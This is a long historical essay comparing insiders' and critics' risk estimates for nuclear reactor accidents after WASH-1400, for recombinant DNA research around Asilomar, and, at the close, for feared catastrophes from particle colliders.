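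The physicists' most useful advice was qualitative. They criticised regulators for testing designs almost entirely against a few simplified accident scenarios, and they asked for better-designed controls and more simulator training for operators.

### What the Lewis Committee found

In July 1977, after complaints from Congressman Morris Udall, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set up a second review. Harold Lewis, the physicist who had led the American Physical Society group, chaired it. Its seven members included past critics and defenders of WASH-1400. Frank von Hippel of Princeton University had also served on the earlier group, and Walter Loewenstein worked for the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body. The committee's findings were therefore not purely the judgment of outsiders.

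Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, could not tell whether the accident probabilities in Rasmussen's study were too high or too low, because they had found errors in both directions and had no way to weigh them. They did believe that the study's error bounds were "greatly understated", though they could not say by how much. The study gave operators too little credit for improvising, as they had during the Browns Ferry fire, and it often used cautious regulatory values for uncertain quantities. Both would make the estimate too high. It also treated common-cause failures inadequately and might have missed some accident sequences, which would make the estimate too low. The committee did not accept that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added only negligibly to the risk.

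The later record mildly supports the complaint about Rasmussen's error bounds. Most worldwide counts of core melts fall near or above the upper end of his range. But this is weak evidence because it is a single result, and even a well-made 90% range should miss one time in ten.

In a footnote, von Hippel went further and doubted that anyone could use the method to show, with high confidence, that the chance of a core melt was well below the limit set by operating experience. The largest commercial reactors had then run for about 300 reactor-years without a melt. By the rule of three, that record could only exclude rates above about one in 100 per reactor-year, and Rasmussen's figure was 200 times lower. The accident six months later fits von Hippel's warning about confidence, but it can't confirm an estimate, because he gave none.

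Lewis and colleagues' most practical criticism was that the Commission's research and regulation did not adequately reflect what WASH-1400 had shown about small leaks, human error and *transients* (temporary upsets in a reactor's pressure, temperature or power). Three Mile Island involved all three. So one of the best warnings before the accident was advice to take the insiders' own study more seriously.

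On 18 January 1979 the Commission accepted the committee's findings. In a statement to Congress from its chairman, Hendrie (1979), it withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement" of the study's Executive Summary, the part that most politicians and journalists had read. It also said it did not regard the overall risk estimate as reliable. In its 1975 press release, the Commission had put the yearly chance that a reactor accident would kill someone living near a plant at one in five billion.

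The withdrawal, which came ten weeks before the core at Three Mile Island melted, was partial. The Commission still wanted its staff to use probabilistic risk assessment more widely, especially to compare accident sequences. But it told them to mention how hard it was to be highly confident in estimates well below the values set by experience, which was close to von Hippel's point.

### The industry's factor of 12

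EPRI, the utilities' research institute, thought Rasmussen had been too pessimistic. It said the mean in WASH-1400 was too high by a factor of 12, though it agreed that the error bars were too narrow, by a factor of 13. EPRI published these figures in June 1979, after the accident, in a reply to the Lewis Committee, but the judgments behind them came from a critique its contractors had written in 1975. Most of the contractors' original staff had worked on WASH-1400.

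*Probabilistic Safety Analysis V* (Erdmann and Kelly, 1979) lists the adjustments. The reviewers lowered the estimated melt frequency by a factor of two because operators and designers would learn from experience, by three because the study had been too hard on operators, and by two for the study's treatment of pipe breaks and steam explosions. Together these lowered the estimate by a factor of 12, and all three were largely matters of judgment. The adjustment for operators looked wrong almost at once. The reviewers had assumed that knowledgeable staff, given enough time, could bring a dangerous sequence to a safe shutdown, but at Three Mile Island the staff had more than two hours and cut back the emergency cooling.

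The factor of 12 is also a smaller reduction than it sounds. In the rebuttal's abstract, the factor applies to the mean, but Erdmann and Kelly apply it to the median. They treat the uncertainty as log-normal, a skewed distribution whose mean rises above its median as the range widens. They also widened Rasmussen's uncertainty range from a factor of five in either direction to about 20. For a 90% range, that moves the mean from 1.6 times the median to about 5.3 times, so cutting the median twelvefold lowers the mean less than fourfold.

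Applying the industry's median to Rasmussen's estimate of one in 20,000 gives one melt in 240,000 reactor-years, with an upper limit of about one in 12,000. Even at that limit, the chance of a melt in the roughly 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island would have been only about 3%.

EPRI also made a weaker claim, that WASH-1400 could not have understated the risk of a melt by more than a factor of four. *WASH-1400: A Comparison of Experience and Prediction*, a 1981 article in *Nuclear Technology*, repeated the claim after comparing the study with the operating experience of reactors worldwide. Four times Rasmussen's figure is one melt in 5,000 reactor-years. The American record is now one in about 5,150, so this claim has held up much better than the factor of 12.

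### Campaigners, insurers and the public

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977) challenged WASH-1400 from outside the government. The Union combined technical training with campaigning. The physicist Bernard Cohen, a defender of nuclear power, later summarised its estimate as one meltdown in 2,000 reactor-years, with an average of 5,000 deaths per meltdown. He summarised the WASH-1400 estimate as one in 20,000 reactor-years, with an average of 400 deaths, most of them from delayed cancers.

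Some of the Union's other claims have fared worse. In the early 1970s it argued that emergency cooling systems might not work after a large pipe break. The Atomic Energy Commission tightened its rules in 1973 after long hearings. From 1978, engineers at a small test reactor in Idaho simulated such breaks, and the fuel stayed cooler than they had calculated. The Union's director, Daniel Ford, also accused Rasmussen's sponsors of designing the study to find reactors safe, but the Lewis Committee found too little evidence for the charge.

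John Gofman is harder to classify because he had both an insider's knowledge and a campaigner's stake. He was a physician and nuclear chemist who had worked at the Atomic Energy Commission's Livermore laboratory before he became a leading opponent of nuclear power. In his best-known early estimate, he and Arthur Tamplin calculated that there would be 32,000 extra cancer deaths a year if every American received the maximum radiation dose that the rules allowed. Average exposure from nuclear plants was never close to that limit, and the estimate was not a forecast of deaths from accidents. In 1986 he forecast that the Chernobyl accident would cause about a million cancers, roughly half of them fatal.

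Critics often asked why nobody would fully insure reactors if they were so safe. In 1957 private companies would offer no more than $60 million of liability cover per plant. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover and capped the industry's liability at the total.

The insurers' limit is poor evidence of how often accidents would happen, and they published no accident probability. At one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, paying the full $60 million each time would cost an average of $3,000 per reactor per year. Insurers limit their cover on a single site because one very large claim could ruin them, however improbable it is. Brookhaven's 1957 report had put the worst-case property damage at $7 billion, more than a hundred times what the companies offered. The insurers were cautious because the possible loss was so large and so little was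 known about its probability.

The public's fears followed a similar pattern. In the late 1970s the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein asked people in Oregon to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Members of the League of Women Voters and college students both put nuclear power first, while professional risk assessors put it twentieth. Yet the League members typically estimated that nuclear power killed only about 20 Americans in an average year, fewer than the technical estimate of 100 that the psychologists used for comparison. For an especially disastrous year, they multiplied their estimate by about 100, to some 2,000 deaths. The psychologists didn't ask how often such a year would come, so the members' judgment of its frequency can't be scored.

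### Scoring the frequency

Only the Union of Concerned Scientists proposed a higher core melt rate than Rasmussen's. The likelihood ratio between the two rates depends on which accidents are counted. The table extends each worldwide count to late 2026 by assuming no further melts, and it assumes that melts occur independently at a constant rate.

| Record | Melts | Reactor-years | Union (1 in 2,000) against Rasmussen (1 in 20,000) | Rasmussen against the industry's median (1 in 240,000) |
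|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 5,150 | Even | 9 to 1 for Rasmussen |
| Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima | 3 | 21,000 | 13 to 1 for Rasmussen | 660 to 1 for Rasmussen |
| Rose and Sweeting's list | 4 | 21,000 | 1.3 to 1 for Rasmussen | 7,900 to 1 for Rasmussen |
| Raju's list, Fukushima as one | 6 | 21,000 | 79 to 1 for the Union | 1.1 million to 1 for Rasmussen |

The American record supports the two estimates almost equally. Over 5,150 reactor-years, the Union's rate implies 2.6 melts and Rasmussen's implies 0.26, so the chance of exactly one melt, the actual number, was about 20% under either estimate. Just after Three Mile Island, the record favored the Union's estimate by about 8 to 1, but the years since then without another melt have removed that advantage.

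The worldwide counts don't firmly settle the question either, because both estimates were for American plants of the 1970s and the choice of count can favor either side. The true rate probably lay between the two estimates. The industry's revision is the least accurate whichever count is used, although the people who wrote it knew the technology as well as anyone.

### Deaths, land and money

WASH-1400 estimated that the worst accident it considered would cause 3,300 early deaths, about 45,000 later cancer deaths and $14 billion in property damage, with odds of about one in a billion per reactor-year. The accidents that have actually happened were quite different.

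| Accident | Deaths from acute radiation sickness | Projected later cancer deaths | Cost and displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island, 1979 | 0 | About 1 | About $1 billion for the clean-up |
| Chernobyl, 1986 | 28 in the first year | 4,000 to 9,000 in the most affected areas; about 16,000 across Europe | Hundreds of billions of dollars; about 350,000 people moved |
| Fukushima, 2011 | 0 | No increase large enough to detect | ¥23.4 trillion (about $160 billion); about 160,000 people evacuated |

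At Chernobyl, acute radiation sickness killed plant workers and firefighters, and an explosion and falling debris killed two more workers. No member of the public has died of acute radiation sickness after a power-reactor accident, which is consistent with Rasmussen's low estimates for early public deaths. This is a weak test of those estimates, because 21,000 reactor-years without such a death can only rule out fatal accident rates above about one per 7,000 reactor-years.

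Later cancers are much harder to score because nobody can count most of them. The World Health Organization's projection of up to 4,000 deaths covers about 600,000 heavily exposed people, of whom more than 100,000 would die of cancer anyway. Its figure of 9,000 also covers several million residents of contaminated areas, and the figure of 16,000 comes from its cancer research agency. All three extrapolate from the risks seen at higher doses to very small doses. The UN's scientific committee on radiation considers that extrapolation so uncertain that it declined to project a total. Thyroid cancer is an exception because it is rare in children. By 2015, 19,000 cases had been found among people who were under 18 at the time of the accident, and the committee attributes about a quarter of them to radiation. Few of those patients have died of the disease.

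Gofman's forecast of nearly half a million deaths was very probably far too high. It is about 30 times the projection for the whole of Europe, and it depends on a much higher risk per unit of dose than the main scientific committees have found in their reviews of Japanese atomic-bomb survivors.

The Union's average of 5,000 deaths per melt is harder to dismiss. The three accidents average between about 3,000 and 5,300 projected cancer deaths each, much closer to the Union's figure than to Rasmussen's 400. Nearly all of those deaths come from Chernobyl, where the reactor had no Western-style containment building and was one neither side had studied. Without Chernobyl, the projected average is close to zero and even Rasmussen's figure looks too high. The common summary that critics were right about frequency and wrong about deaths is therefore correct about Gofman's estimate of deaths, but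 not about the Union, whose two estimates could both still be right.

Neither side anticipated the harm from evacuation in its death estimates. Japanese authorities have recognised more than 2,300 deaths in Fukushima prefecture as related to the disaster, not counting people killed directly by the earthquake and tsunami. Many were elderly people who died after leaving hospitals and care homes or after long displacement. Some had fled the tsunami rather than the reactors, so the number of deaths due to the nuclear accident is uncertain, but it almost certainly exceeds the number of radiation deaths there. The government has attributed one worker's death from lung cancer to radiation, for the purpose of compensation.

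WASH-1400 was least accurate about the financial cost of accidents. It estimated that the worst case would cost $14 billion, or roughly $80 billion in 2023 prices, excluding damage to the plant itself. The Japanese government's 2023 estimate for Fukushima is about $105 billion, excluding the cost of dismantling the reactors. WASH-1400 put the probability of its worst case at one in a billion per reactor-year, which implies a chance of about one in 48,000 of even one such accident in the world's operating history. Yet Fukushima cost more than that worst case, and Chernobyl probably did too. Part of the excess at Fukushima arose because three reactors melted down and Japan chose a very strict clean-up target. Still, the American Physical Society group had said in 1975 that the draft underestimated land contamination, and even the corrected study's cost estimate was too low. The American insurance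 scheme, in which all reactor owners now share the cost of a large accident, can raise about $16 billion.

### Did the warnings change the record?

The American record gives some support to the idea that the critics were right about the reactors of the 1970s but now look wrong because of later repairs. If the melt rate had stayed constant, the country's only melt would have had about an 8% chance of happening in the first 400 of 5,150 reactor-years, as it did. At the Union's rate of one melt in 2,000 reactor-years, there was about a 9% chance of no melt in the 4,750 reactor-years since then. Either that rate was too high from the start, or the plants became safer.

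Safety practices did change, but mostly after the Three Mile Island accident. EPRI Journal (1980) credits two bodies that the industry set up in response, the Nuclear Safety Analysis Center and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, with shifting attention to the more probable accident sequences and to how operators and machines work together. The American Physical Society group had asked for better controls and training four years before the accident, and the Lewis Committee had asked for more work on likely accidents six months before it. Insiders prompted repairs too. Rasmussen's team had found that a problem with certain valves was the largest contributor to the melt risk in pressurised-water plants, and Lewis and colleagues reported in 1978 that the problem had already been dealt with at the affected reactors. Nobody can say how much of the later improvement came from outside criticism,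 from the insiders' own analysis and from the shock of the accident.

At Fukushima, the plant's owner did not act in time on outside specialists' estimate of the earthquake risk. In 2002 a Japanese government panel of earthquake experts put the chance of a large tsunami-generating earthquake somewhere along the Japan Trench at about 20% within 30 years. In 2008 engineers at the owner, Tokyo Electric Power, used the panel's work to calculate that a wave could reach 15.7 metres at the site, far above the 5.7 metres that the plant could then withstand. Managers asked for further study and had built no new defences when a wave of about that height struck in March 2011.

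## Who was right about recombinant DNA?

In the reactor disputes, the companies selling the technology were the most confident that it was safe. The first warnings about genetic engineering came from the biologists developing it, who stopped some of their own experiments before any government asked them to.

*Recombinant DNA* is DNA that scientists have joined together from different sources. This became easy in 1972, when biologists in California isolated EcoRI, a *restriction enzyme*, which is a protein that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs. EcoRI leaves short tails at each cut, and any two pieces of DNA with these tails stick together, whatever species they came from. A biologist could cut open a *plasmid*, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, insert a foreign gene, and return the ring to a bacterium. As the bacterium multiplied, it would make billions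 of copies of the gene.

Biologists nearly always used the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. Their standard strain, K-12, came from a hospital patient in the 1920s and had been growing in laboratories ever since. Plasmids can pass from one bacterium to another, so a gene that started in K-12 might end up in a hardier relative.

### The experiment that Berg called off

In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), Donald Fredrickson, who directed the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) for most of the dispute, traces the alarm to the summer of 1971. Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, told a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York about a plan to put DNA from the virus SV40 into *E. coli*. SV40 comes from monkeys, causes tumours in hamsters, and makes human cells in a dish look like tumour cells. Robert Pollack,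 who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that if the bacteria escaped and settled in people's intestines, they might spread cancer genes through the population. Berg consulted colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

SV40 had contaminated early polio vaccines, so there was already some evidence about its effects in people. In January 1973 about 100 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to review the hazards of tumour viruses. The available data on several million vaccinated people showed no change in cancer rates, and the scientists found no proof that any virus they studied caused human cancer. These findings were more reassuring about brief exposure to the virus than about a gut bacterium that might copy the virus's genes for years.

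Biologists also feared that *E. coli* might acquire the gene for a poison such as botulinum toxin, or pass antibiotic resistance to bacteria that cause disease. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes one of the more unusual fears, that *E. coli* given the ability to digest cellulose might destroy the roughage in people's diets and cause bowel disease.

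### From a pause to graded containment

In June 1973 Herbert Boyer, a biochemist in San Francisco, told a conference how easily scientists could use EcoRI to join DNA from different sources. The participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 he and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to plasmids or to other viral DNA. The letter gave no probability of harm. Every laboratory is thought to have complied.

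About 150 people, mostly molecular biologists, met at Asilomar from 24 to 27 February 1975 to decide what should replace the pause. They agreed to match the precautions for each experiment to their guess of its danger. *Physical containment* ranged from careful bench work to sealed laboratories. *Biological containment*, which the British-based biologist Sydney Brenner championed, meant using bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. The most dangerous experiments would still have to wait.

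A large majority backed the final statement, and four or five people opposed it. The vote does not reliably show how dangerous the participants thought the work was. The evening before, a law professor had described how scientists could be sued if their organisms hurt anyone, and Berg told Grace that the lawyers' session changed the outcome of the meeting. Many participants also expected the government to regulate them if they did not regulate themselves. Stanley Cohen, a Stanford geneticist who had developed the technique with Boyer, said later that people who disagreed had been afraid to speak.

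NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules the next day and issued full guidelines in 1976. The guidelines applied only to research it funded, but companies generally followed them too.

### Who took which side

The table lists some of the best-known participants in the dispute. Watson, Cohen, Lewis and Curtiss were insiders because the rules applied to experiments they or their laboratories were doing or wanted to do. The others were closer to outside specialists, although Sinsheimer had worked on viral DNA for years.

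| Biologist | Position | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| James Watson | Director of Cold Spring Harbor, which studied tumour viruses | Signed the 1974 letter, but by February 1975 wanted to end the pause without strict rules |
| Stanley Cohen | Co-inventor of the gene-splicing technique | Signed the letter, but voted against the Asilomar statement |
| Andrew Lewis | NIH virologist who studied hybrid viruses | Wanted animal-virus work to wait for weakened hosts |
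| Roy Curtiss | Bacterial geneticist who built new plasmids | Wanted tighter limits in 1974, but saw almost no danger by 1977 |
| Ephraim Anderson | British public-health expert on gut bacteria | Thought the alarm was overdone |
| Bernard Davis | Bacterial physiologist at Harvard | Thought only laboratory workers could be at risk |
| Robert Sinsheimer | Head of biology at the California Institute of Technology | Feared breaching a natural barrier between bacteria and higher organisms |
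| Erwin Chargaff | DNA chemist at Columbia | Thought that a new organism, once released, could never be recalled |
| George Wald | Harvard biologist with a Nobel Prize for work on vision | Warned of new diseases and new sources of cancer |

Davis made the most systematic argument for safety. He reasoned that bacteria in the gut are constantly exposed to DNA from other organisms, so many of the combinations people feared must already have arisen naturally. If such a combination helped a bacterium compete, it would already be widespread. A laboratory-made version would therefore die out, though it might first infect someone who handled it.

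His argument depended on genes crossing between distant species in nature, which nobody had established in 1975. Sinsheimer assumed instead that bacteria and higher organisms had exchanged few genes as they evolved, and he thought nobody could predict what would happen once people mixed their genes. Chargaff's point about irreversibility applied even if a disaster was improbable, because a laboratory that released a harmful microbe might be unable to undo the mistake.

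Financial and professional interests do not explain well who took which side. Berg and his co-signatories had good reason to want the work to continue, yet they asked for it to stop. Cohen did have a stake in fewer restrictions. Stanford applied for a patent on the technique in November 1974, during the pause (Yi 2025, *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate*). But his view of the danger was closer to what later happened than Chargaff's or Wald's, and neither of them stood to profit.

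Insiders' judgment was nevertheless sometimes self-serving. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer, an NIH biochemist who helped to organise Asilomar, all noticed that colleagues tended to think their own experiments safe and other people's risky. Pollack said he would probably have explained away his own worries if they had threatened his work. Grace points out that the pattern also has an innocent explanation, since scientists know most about their own experiments. If all the experiments were safe, the scientists' mistake was to overestimate the risk of other people's.

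Generalists also judged the risks, in Cambridge, Massachusetts. In the summer of 1976, after Harvard proposed a new containment laboratory, the city council halted the riskier work in the city and appointed a review board of mostly non-scientists. The board heard Wald and other opponents as well as the researchers. In January 1977 it recommended letting the work go ahead under the NIH rules with a few extra precautions. The molecular biologists at Asilomar had reached much the same position, though the board relied on their evidence and started from their rules.

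### What the infectious-disease specialists knew

Few molecular biologists had studied how bacteria cause disease. Many came from chemistry or physics, and experienced microbiologists were horrified to see them pour live cultures down the sink. Boyer recalled that people arrived at Asilomar "not knowing much about microbiology, infectious diseases and so on".

Some of the missing knowledge was available at the meeting. Anderson and another British bacteriologist, William Smith, had fed K-12 to human volunteers. The bacteria disappeared from the gut within days and rarely passed on their plasmids. One of the Asilomar working groups had also considered how unlikely K-12 was to become dangerous. But Fredrickson says the debate moved too fast for people to think through such calculations, and specialists settled the question only when they met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977.

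At the Falmouth workshop, chaired by the infectious-disease physician Sherwood Gorbach, specialists explained that a bacterium needs many traits to cause an epidemic. It has to survive stomach acid, compete with the bacteria already in the gut, attach to the gut wall, resist the body's defences, damage the host and spread to other people. After 50 years in laboratories, K-12 had lost much of what it needed even to live in the gut. Researchers had tried to make K-12 dangerous by giving it genes from harmful bacteria, and had failed. A fragment of animal DNA was much less likely to make it dangerous by accident.

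Gorbach reported to NIH that the participants agreed unanimously that inserting DNA into K-12 in the laboratory could not turn it into an epidemic pathogen. Some of them objected when others treated this conclusion as a general finding of safety. The conclusion did not rule out harm to one infected person, or the transfer of a dangerous gene from K-12 to a wild strain better able to live in people.

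The specialists replaced a vague possibility with a list of steps that an epidemic would require, and showed that K-12 failed at several of them. But expertise in bacteria did not by itself make people confident. Curtiss had as much of it as almost anyone, and in August 1974 he sent the signatories of Berg's letter a 16-page memorandum on how *E. coli* might become hazardous.

Curtiss changed his mind while working on containment. His group spent more than a year making a K-12 strain that could not survive outside the laboratory. The strain, χ1776, needed chemicals that are scarce in the gut, and bile killed it. In April 1977 he wrote to Fredrickson that putting foreign DNA into K-12 posed no danger to people, except perhaps to an extremely careless worker. He had reached this conclusion before the Falmouth workshop, from his own experiments and other researchers' work on K-12.

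The weakened strains could survive a little better than biologists believed. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that he and his colleagues later repeated some of the tests and found that strains disabled in this way could live on the nutrients that spilled out when the team broke open wild *E. coli* nearby. This could also happen after an escape, because wild and laboratory bacteria often end up in the same places, including sewers.

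### Feeding tumour-virus genes to mice

Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin, virologists at NIH, designed an experiment to test the fear that had stopped Berg. They used polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice. A tiny amount of the virus can infect a mouse, which then makes antibodies that are easy to detect. This made polyoma in mice a good test of whether bacteria carrying tumour-virus DNA could infect an animal.

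Rowe and Martin planned to do the experiment in a maximum-containment laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. The work alarmed people, and a local resident sued to stop it. A federal judge let it proceed in 1978.

Rowe, Martin and their colleagues inserted the complete polyoma DNA into plasmids, put the plasmids into χ1776, and gave the live bacteria to mice by mouth or by injection. They then tested the animals' blood for antibodies. The bacteria did not infect the mice by either route.

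They also needed to know what would happen if bacteria burst inside an animal and released the viral DNA. In a companion study, *Biological activity of polyoma viral DNA in mice and hamsters* (Israel, Chan and colleagues, 1979), the same group tested the bare DNA. Injected DNA was about 10,000 to 100,000 times less efficient at infecting mice than whole virus particles, but the average infective dose was still only 0.0001 to 0.001 micrograms. Mice that ate microgram quantities, at least 1,000 times the dose that worked by injection, did not become infected. Swallowing the DNA, the most likely route for a laboratory accident, therefore seemed far less dangerous than injecting it.

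But some mice became infected when the group injected them with a bacteria-attacking virus that carried two copies of polyoma DNA joined end to end. In *Nature* in 1979, the biologists Barbara Rosenberg and Lee Simon argued that other scientists had made too much of the negative results and too little of the positive ones. The positive results did undercut the claim that cloning could never produce an infectious agent. They did not justify the original fear of an epidemic, because they depended on injection and on an unusual arrangement of the DNA. Ordinary polyoma virus, which biologists had handled for years, would also have been far more dangerous to the mice.

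The experiment tested only one virus in one animal, and it could not show whether a fragment of another animal's DNA might cause harm in a different way. But it was designed so that it could have confirmed the fear, which made a negative result more informative than further argument.

### Holliday multiplies the odds

In February 1977 the British geneticist Robin Holliday tried to quantify the danger in a *New Scientist* article called "Should genetic engineers be contained?". He considered *shotgun experiments*, in which biologists cut up all of an organism's DNA and put the unsorted pieces into bacteria. He listed the sequence of steps needed for an accident, estimated the probability of each, and multiplied the probabilities.

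Holliday estimated the chance of the least serious kind of accident at about one in 100 billion per experiment. If ten scientists in each of 100 laboratories each did 100 such experiments a year, there would be 100,000 experiments a year, and such an accident would happen about once in a million years.

The method had the same weakness as General Electric's 1966 reactor calculation, because a careless laboratory would be more likely both to grow the wrong organism and to let someone swallow it. Nobody had measured most of the probabilities either. The estimate was useful mainly because it made Holliday's assumptions visible, so a critic could dispute one step and see how much the total changed.

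The safety record cannot confirm Holliday's figure. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done "hundreds of millions" of recombinant DNA experiments without incident. If the number was 300 million, the rule of three puts the 95% upper limit on the risk at about one in 100 million per experiment, which is 1,000 times his estimate. The record is therefore consistent with Holliday's estimate, but also with a risk several hundred times higher.

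### The rules relax and the record grows

NIH first relaxed its rules substantially at the end of 1978, when it exempted some experiments and lowered the required containment for many others. Rowe and Martin's group did not publish their main mouse results until March 1979, so those results mostly supported later relaxations. By then Singer was complaining that the rules were changing too slowly. LeRoy Walters, a bioethicist who served on the NIH committee that oversaw the rules, writes in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the committee had essentially completed its original task by about 1982.

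Looking back after 20 years, Berg and Singer (1995) reported in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that millions of experiments had taken place without incident and that nobody had documented a public-health hazard from the technology. They wrote that the "overwhelming assessment" was that the scientists who had seen no risk at all were correct. This was a concession, because Berg and Singer had helped to lead the call for caution. They added that genes do move between species in nature, which removed much of the basis for Sinsheimer's fear and supported Davis's main premise.

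Another discovery made animal genes less worrying. In 1977 biologists found that most animal genes contain interruptions that the cell has to edit out before it can use the gene. Bacteria lack the machinery to do this, so they usually cannot make a working protein from an unmodified animal gene. The people who reassured the public in 1975 were therefore right partly for a reason none of them knew.

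"No documented hazard" is a slightly weaker claim than "no harm". The historian Sheldon Krimsky pointed out that nobody had set up programmes to check whether laboratory workers were becoming infected. In 1986 several unusual cancers among scientists at the Pasteur Institute in Paris, some of whom had done genetic engineering, led to an inquiry. The scientists had also worked with radioactive materials and cancer-causing chemicals, and later studies did not establish that recombinant DNA was responsible. An epidemic of the kind feared in 1974 would have been noticed, but a small increase in illness among laboratory workers could have been missed.

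This verdict still stood at Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary in 2025. Yi is more concerned with who controlled the technology and who profited from it than with whether the original biological fears came true. When scientists returned to Asilomar that February, they discussed dangerous pathogens, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms. Ordinary gene cloning, the subject of the 1975 meeting, was no longer a major worry. Many of the scientists were also concerned about *mirror bacteria*, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules, which might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In December 2024, 38 scientists, some of whom had hoped to build such organisms, had called for nobody to make them.

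Other work has shown that combining genes can make a microbe unexpectedly dangerous. Around 2000, Australian researchers added a mouse immune-system gene to mousepox virus, hoping to make a contraceptive vaccine for pests. The altered virus killed mice that normally resist mousepox. It was not a danger to people, and unlike K-12, the original virus was already adapted to infecting its host. But the result shows that the general worry in the 1970s was not physically absurd, as some fears about new technologies have been.

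### How much credit do the optimists deserve?

Watson, Cohen and Davis were closer to the truth than Chargaff, Sinsheimer and Wald on the narrow question of whether ordinary gene cloning in E. coli K-12 would cause an epidemic. It is harder to say how much better their judgment was, because almost nobody except Holliday gave a numerical estimate of the risk.

Even Berg's position is uncertain. Four decades later, when he knew the outcome, he told Grace that members of his committee had believed the experiments "probably had little or no risk", though none of them could say the risk was zero. If he remembered correctly, they disagreed with Watson more about how to act than about how large the risk was.

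The outcome is weak evidence of who judged the risk better, as some invented figures show. Suppose Watson gave a 0.1% chance that gene cloning in K-12 would prove dangerous enough to cause an epidemic, Berg gave 2%, and Wald gave 50%. The absence of an epidemic would favour Watson over Berg by only 1.02 to 1, and over Wald by 2 to 1. The hundreds of millions of experiments hardly change these ratios, because people were mainly unsure whether this whole kind of experiment was dangerous. But the record is strong evidence against anyone who expected occasional disasters. A critic who predicted one epidemic per million experiments would have expected about 300 by 2004.

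Containment might explain part of the good safety record, but it cannot explain most of it, because biologists did the great majority of the experiments after NIH had relaxed the rules. Berg and Singer noted that even good high schools were doing some of them by 1995. The early precautions may have mattered more while laboratories were still learning to handle bacteria safely. Berg and Church told Grace that better laboratory practice was one of Asilomar's most valuable results. It also protected workers from natural microbes.

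The record is much weaker evidence about the experiments that scientists did not do. NIH still requires special approval to clone genes for the most potent toxins, or to give a disease-causing microbe resistance to a drug that doctors need to treat it. These experiments closely resemble the first type in Berg's 1974 letter. The safety of ordinary gene cloning is not evidence that they would have been safe too.

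Whether the pause was sensible depends on what people knew in 1974 and on how much the precautions slowed research. Walters estimates that Asilomar and the NIH rules delayed the research by two or three years at most. If there was a 1% chance of an epidemic and the precautions would have halved it, they were worth taking as long as an epidemic would have been more than 200 times as bad as the delay. An epidemic of infectious cancer would easily have been that bad. The case for the 1974 pause is stronger than the case for keeping strict rules in 1978, because by then Curtiss's work and the Falmouth workshop had made the danger look much smaller.

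Grace is less sure that the precautions would have worked if the danger had been real. If an organism would otherwise escape about once a month, procedures that halved the chance would help a lot if it caused stomach aches, but would delay disaster by only about a month if it could destroy civilisation. She also doubts that the scientists would have shut down their field over a moderate but unproven risk, because they badly wanted to continue and some thought it wrong to restrict research at all.

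Krimsky and other historians criticise Asilomar for considering too few dangers. The participants concentrated on accidents in experiments they wanted to do themselves. David Baltimore, another organiser, told the opening session that weapons and the genetic engineering of people were off the agenda. Berg and Singer defend this as a deliberate choice, made because time was short and those uses seemed remote. Science for the People, an activist group that included molecular biologists, had complained in an open letter to the conference that scientists should not make such decisions without the public.

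Asilomar's omission of weapons looks worst in hindsight. One of its working groups had warned that military use was perhaps the greatest danger of altering microbes, and had asked for a treaty to ban it. The Biological Weapons Convention already covered all biological weapons, and it came into force a month after the meeting. The Soviet Union signed it, then secretly used recombinant DNA to develop microbes that could resist antibiotics and vaccines.

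## How did physicists rule out a collider catastrophe, and did their reasoning hold?

In 1999 physicists had to consider an accident that, unlike a reactor accident or a laboratory escape, would leave no witnesses. Brookhaven National Laboratory, on Long Island, was about to switch on the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which would smash gold nuclei together head-on at nearly the speed of light. Some people feared that it could destroy the Earth. The same fear returned in 2008, when CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory near Geneva, prepared to start the more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC).

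*The Black Hole Case* (Johnson 2009), a legal study of the disputes, traces the alarm to the letters page of *Scientific American*. Walter Wagner, a former radiation-safety officer, suggested there that RHIC might create black holes. The theoretical physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible, but added that RHIC might instead make "strangelets", though he thought a disaster from them "not plausible". Newspapers picked up the strangelet remark.

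Brookhaven's director asked four physicists to review the dangers: Wit Busza, Robert Jaffe, Jack Sandweiss and Wilczek himself. Busza led one of RHIC's experiments, so the panel was not independent. Three theorists at CERN, which was planning similar experiments, wrote their own assessment.

### Three ways to lose a planet

Protons and neutrons consist of two kinds of quark, up and down. A *strangelet* is a hypothetical lump of matter that also contains many of a heavier kind, the strange quark. Some theorists think such matter could be more stable than ordinary nuclei. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because it would repel other nuclei and stay in the collider wall as an unusual atom. A negatively charged one would attract and absorb a nucleus, which would make it positive. But it could then capture electrons until it became negative again and absorbed another nucleus.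 It would grow faster as it got bigger, and might eventually turn the Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

The second fear was *vacuum decay*. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, and a violent enough collision might tip a small region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. The third fear was a black hole that would swallow the surrounding matter faster than it lost mass.

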